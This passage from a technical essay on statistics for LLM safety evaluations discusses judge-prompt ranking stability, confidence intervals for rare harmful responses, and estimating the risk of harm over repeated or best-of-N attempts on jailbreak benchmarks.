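A researcher could test whether Zhang's rankings are stable by running a crossed experiment, in which every response from every model is labelled with every judge prompt. Each of the six models would answer the 400 behaviours five times at the temperature its users get, producing 12,000 responses. Labelling them with all 12 prompts would produce 144,000 labels. Labelling one response per model and behaviour a second time with each prompt would add 28,800, bringing the total to about six times the number in Zhang's main analysis.

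The researcher needs the second labels to measure the judge's own noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) used a similar design with three judgments of each answer, because one judgment can't separate noise from a judge's consistent reaction to a particular answer. The researcher should also keep Zhang's greedy responses to check whether sampling changes the order of the models.

Three comparisons of rankings would then separate the causes of instability:

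| Responses | Judge prompt | What lowers tau |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | The judge's wording and noise |
| Different | Same | Generation noise and judge noise |
| Different | Different | All of these |

If tau stayed close to 1 when only the responses changed, Zhang's single responses would be good enough for the ranking. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet are the most likely to swap places, because their rates differ by at most 1.8 points under the six prompts that ask for an overall verdict. DeepSeek's rate is at least 5 points higher than any other model's under every prompt, so ordinary generation noise would rarely move it from last place.

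The behaviour bootstrap suits claims about new behaviours. For claims about the same 400 behaviours, the corrected within-behaviour bootstrap should use the same drawn generations for all 12 prompts, because drawing them separately for each prompt would add noise that cancels out when the prompts share responses. Claims about prompts outside the 12 require resampling or modelling the prompts as well. Anand shows that adding items can't reduce the error from a judge that favours particular models.

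A judge can favour particular models by making more mistakes on their style of response. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that its judges labelled 37.9% of non-violating responses as violating and missed 16.4% of violating ones. The correct labels also seemed to depend more on which model wrote the response than on which person labelled it. Having people carefully label a sample of responses would therefore help to show which prompt's ranking is right. Agreement between prompts can't establish this.

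The researcher also needs to know how high the reversal rate would be if the models did not differ. Anand created pairs with a true difference of exactly zero by collecting extra sets of answers from 12 systems under unchanged settings. In the crossed experiment, two sets of generations from GPT-4.1 could be compared as if they came from different models. If Zhang's rule gave a reversal rate near 50% for that comparison, the 51.5% for GPT-4.1 and MiniMax would be much less remarkable.

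These results depend on each repeat being newly generated. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were at first identical copies because the service was returning stored replies. Anand noticed only because the logs recorded an identifier for each response. Without that check, the judges would have appeared perfectly consistent.

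## Small benchmarks, rare harms and repeated attempts

Choosing the right resampling unit doesn't guarantee a good interval. A bootstrap only resamples the observed results, so it works badly when a benchmark has few behaviours or when almost none of them produce a harmful response. It also can't show how often a model would fail over many more attempts than the evaluator made.

### No harmful responses in 25 behaviours

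Suppose a developer tests 25 behaviours for one serious hazard, with one generation each, and gets no harmful responses. Every bootstrap resample then contains 25 harmless labels, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. The textbook formula also gives a standard error of zero. But a model with a true harmful rate of 5% would produce no harmful responses in 28% of such tests.

An exact bound comes from finding the rates that would make a clean result surprising. If a new behaviour draws a harmful response with probability p, the chance of none in 25 is (1 − p)²⁵. Setting this to 5% gives

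p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 11.3%

If a model gives no harmful responses on 25 behaviours, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its harmful-response rate is 11.3%, because any higher rate would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. With 400 behaviours instead, the exact bound would be 0.75%. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, which is 12% for 25 behaviours. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses this rule, and *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval* (Turpin, Patin and colleagues, 2023) studies the opposite case, in which every trial succeeds.

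Suppose the developer draws 20 generations for each of the 25 behaviours, and all 500 are harmless. Treating them as 500 independent trials gives an upper bound of 0.6%. That bound is valid for the average rate on these 25 behaviours, but not for new ones. If 10% of behaviours in the wider pool always drew a harmful response and the rest never did, a random list of 25 would include none of the harmful ones 7% of the time. Drawing 2,000 generations per behaviour instead of 20 would not change that probability.

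The right bound for new behaviours depends on the intraclass correlation, which can't be estimated when every label is the same. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* had this problem with children who had received several applications of varnish, so it calculated upper bounds for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. At the same correlations, the design effect gives upper bounds of 0.6%, 6.1% and 11.3% for the 500 harmless generations. The 6.1% is approximate because the bound also depends on how the risk is spread over behaviours. Without evidence about the correlation, 11.3% is the only safe bound of the three.

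An interval designed for small samples doesn't fix this problem if it is calculated from the wrong unit. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests models on games, computed Wilson intervals (a standard small-sample method) as if repeated trials were independent. A bootstrap that resampled whole groups of related trials gave intervals a median of 4.1 times as wide. The paper's figures show the wider of the two intervals, which is sensible in most cases. But if no events occurred, the bootstrap interval would have zero width, and this rule would select the Wilson interval, which ignores the grouping.

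### Better intervals for small benchmarks

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested how often common 95% intervals contain a model's true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, then simulated 200 benchmarks for each accuracy at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse on smaller benchmarks, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

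Zero-width intervals explain much of the shortfall. They occur when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. In this simulation, every score from 0 to N is equally likely, so this happens on a fraction 2/(N + 1) of benchmarks, which is 50% of benchmarks with 3 questions, 18% with 10 and 2% with 100. At 100 questions, these cases account for about three quarters of the 2.5-point shortfall.

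Coverage on safety benchmarks can be worse than this average because harmful-response rates are often close to zero. If the true rate is 2%, 13% of benchmarks with 100 behaviours will have no harmful responses, and both usual methods will have coverage of about 87%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. The standard error is calculated from the candidate rate, so it isn't zero when the observed rate is zero. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior for the overall rate, which becomes Beta(1 + h, 1 + n − h) after h harmful results in n behaviours. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually a little wider. The table shows two-sided 95% intervals, so the exact upper limit for zero harmful behaviours is higher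 than the one-sided limit of 11.3%.

| Method | 0 harmful in 25 | 2 harmful in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −2.6% to 18.6% |
| Behaviour bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 20% |
| Wilson | 0% to 13.3% | 2.2% to 25.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 13.7% | 1.0% to 26.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 13.2% | 2.4% to 25.1% |

With 70 harmful results in 400, the choice of interval hardly matters. The Wilson interval is 14.1% to 21.5%, and the normal approximation gives 13.8% to 21.2%. The uniform prior also has little effect here, because a single prior for the overall rate has only as much influence as two extra behaviours, unlike the separate priors that Longjohn and colleagues gave each prompt.

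For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model with an overall accuracy θ and a parameter d that controls how much accuracy varies between clusters. Each cluster's accuracy is drawn from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, which has mean θ and gives an intraclass correlation of 1/(d + 1). The analyst draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their priors, weights each pair by the likelihood of the observed results, and resamples the pairs in proportion to their weights. The clusters can be families of prompts, or behaviours with several generations each.

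In the simulations with clustered questions, only the Bayesian model had the right coverage at every benchmark size. Miller's clustered standard error gave too little coverage on small benchmarks, as expected with few clusters. But the comparison favoured the Bayesian model, since the data came from the priors it assumes. The model also did well when the true accuracies followed other distributions or were fixed, although the tests with fixed accuracies still drew d from the assumed prior. The prior on d matters a lot when there are no harmful responses. For the 25 behaviours with 20 harmless generations each, the model gives an upper bound of roughly 7%, which is below the conservative 11.3% only because the prior gives weight to lower correlations.

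For two models tested on the same questions, the Bayesian method gives each model a hidden score on each question and allows the two scores to be correlated. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that a simpler method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives. Bonett and Price's method adds 1 to each of the two disagreement counts and 2 to the number of behaviours, then applies the usual paired formula. If two models never disagree on 25 behaviours, the paired bootstrap gives an interval of zero width, while Bonett and Price's method gives ±10.3 points. None of the bootstrap methods Arawjo tested on paired yes/no data reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items, and Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for smaller samples.

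### At least one harmful response in N attempts

A user who gets a refusal can try again. The relevant measure is then the chance of at least one harmful response in N attempts, averaged over behaviours:

risk at N = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N

For Model A, the risk at N = 10 is 25%, because the 40 always-harmful behaviours and nearly all of the 60 whose labels vary between generations produce harm within ten attempts. A model with a 17.5% chance of harm on every behaviour has a risk of 85% at N = 10, while Model D, whose labels never change, stays at 17.5%. An evaluator who samples only one generation per behaviour can't distinguish these three models.

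The case of two attempts shows what is missing. Since 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², and the average of p² is μ² + B,

risk at 2 = 2μ − μ² − B

One generation per behaviour is enough to estimate the harmful rate μ, but estimating the between-behaviour variance B takes two. Using the estimate of B, Model A's risk at N = 2 attempts is 21.3%. Each further attempt adds a higher power of p to the formula, and estimating that term takes one more generation per behaviour.

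Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove the general result. With n generations per behaviour, we can estimate the risk directly for any N up to n. For larger N, the data are usually compatible with a range of risks, even if the number of behaviours is unlimited. The next table applies their method to Model A and shows every risk at N = 10 that would still be possible if we knew exactly how often each count of harmful labels occurs.

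| Generations per behaviour | Possible risk at N = 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% to 85.4% |
| 2 | 22.3% to 45.7% |
| 3 | 25.0% to 33.4% |
| 4 or more | 25.0% |

Model A is an exception because its probabilities take only three values, two of them 0 and 1, and four generations are enough to rule out every other pattern. Real data are rarely so simple. Singh and Singh used 10,000 answers from Llama 3 8B to each of 128 maths problems. After 1,000 attempts, 6.7% of the problems would remain unsolved. With 16 answers per problem, this share could be narrowed only to between 0.09% and 16.8%, even with unlimited problems. With 64 answers, the range was 6.6% to 6.8%.

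When n is at least N, the estimate for each behaviour is the chance that N generations drawn without replacement from its n include at least one harmful one. If 2 of 20 generations were harmful, the estimate for N = 10 is 1 − (10/20 × 9/19) = 76%. Using the observed rate of 10% as p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%. This second method gives estimates that are too low on average because the formula is concave in p.

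### Predicting risk beyond the attempts collected

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) predict the risk at large N by assuming that the pᵢ follow a Beta(α, β) distribution. They fit α and β to the number of harmful results for each behaviour, allowing for noise in those counts. For large N, the share of behaviours that have not yet produced harm is then approximately a constant times N^(−α), so it shrinks faster when α is larger. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) had already derived the same rule for solving problems in repeated attempts.

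Their preferred estimator starts from the share observed after n attempts:

share without harm at N = share without harm at n × (n/N)^α

If 40% of behaviours have produced no harm after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted share with none after 1,000 attempts is 40% × 0.1^0.4 = 16%, so the predicted risk is 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench behaviours, with 12 combinations of attack method, target model and judge. They collected 10,000 attempts per behaviour, then used 100 of them to predict the risk at 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for putting the observed rates directly into the risk formula. The direct method does badly because it assigns zero risk to any behaviour with no harm in 100 attempts. A behaviour with a 0.5% chance of harm per attempt would produce no harm in 100 attempts 61% of the time, but would almost certainly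 produce harm within 1,000.

The average error is small partly because the test was easy. In six of the 12 combinations, the true risk was above 95%, which left little room for error. The average error was 0.8 points for these six and 2.5 for the others. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety estimate, and the worst was too low by 6 points. The Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine combinations.

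A Beta distribution would not fit Model A. With the same mean and intraclass correlation, it predicts a risk of 29% at N = 10 and 47% at N = 1,000, while Model A's risk never exceeds 25%. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a group of behaviours that never produce harm, which would let the curve level off. But we can't tell from 100 harmless generations whether a behaviour has no risk or a risk of 1 in 10,000, so the size of that group would be partly a guess.

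Singh and Singh also found that Beta forecasts could be too high or too low. With 64 answers per problem, the forecasts of the share unsolved after 1,000 attempts were 6% to 43% too high on three sets of results. On the fourth, the forecast was 0.001% when the share was about 0.2%. Testing more behaviours makes the estimate of α more precise if the Beta assumption is right, while sampling more generations per behaviour makes the forecast depend less on that assumption.

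In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the related question of how risk grows as a model receives many different queries. They extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a test set and report successful forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many queries.

### What to resample for repeated attempts

The behaviour bootstrap still works for a claim about new behaviours if the analyst replaces each behaviour's average label with its estimated risk at N. With ten generations for each of Model A's 400 behaviours, a typical 95% interval for the risk at N = 10 is 20.7% to 29.2%. If the estimate relies on a fitted Beta distribution, the analyst should refit the distribution in every resample. The interval formula that Feng and colleagues give for their preferred estimator allows for error in α but not in the observed share at n, so its intervals are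 too narrow for new behaviours.

Resampling generations would bias this measure downward. Suppose a behaviour produced one harmful response in 20. Drawing 20 labels with replacement would miss that response 36% of the time, but a behaviour with no harmful responses could never gain one. The resampled risks at N = 20 would therefore be lower, on average, than the observed value.

N generations per behaviour are enough to compute an interval that generalises to new behaviours, because each set of N attempts acts like a single yes/no label. If the list of behaviours is fixed, estimating the noise without further assumptions takes 2N generations per behaviour, just as it takes two rather than one for an ordinary harmful-response rate.

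When each behaviour has exactly N generations, the analyst can count the behaviours with any harmful response and use a Wilson or exact interval. In the example of 25 behaviours with 20 harmless generations each, the risk at N = 20 for new behaviours is at most 11.3%, with 95% confidence. This is stronger than the result from 25 single harmless generations, which would give the same limit only for the risk of one attempt. But the risk over more attempts could be much higher. Under a bound from Singh and Singh, it could still be as high as 70% at N = 200.
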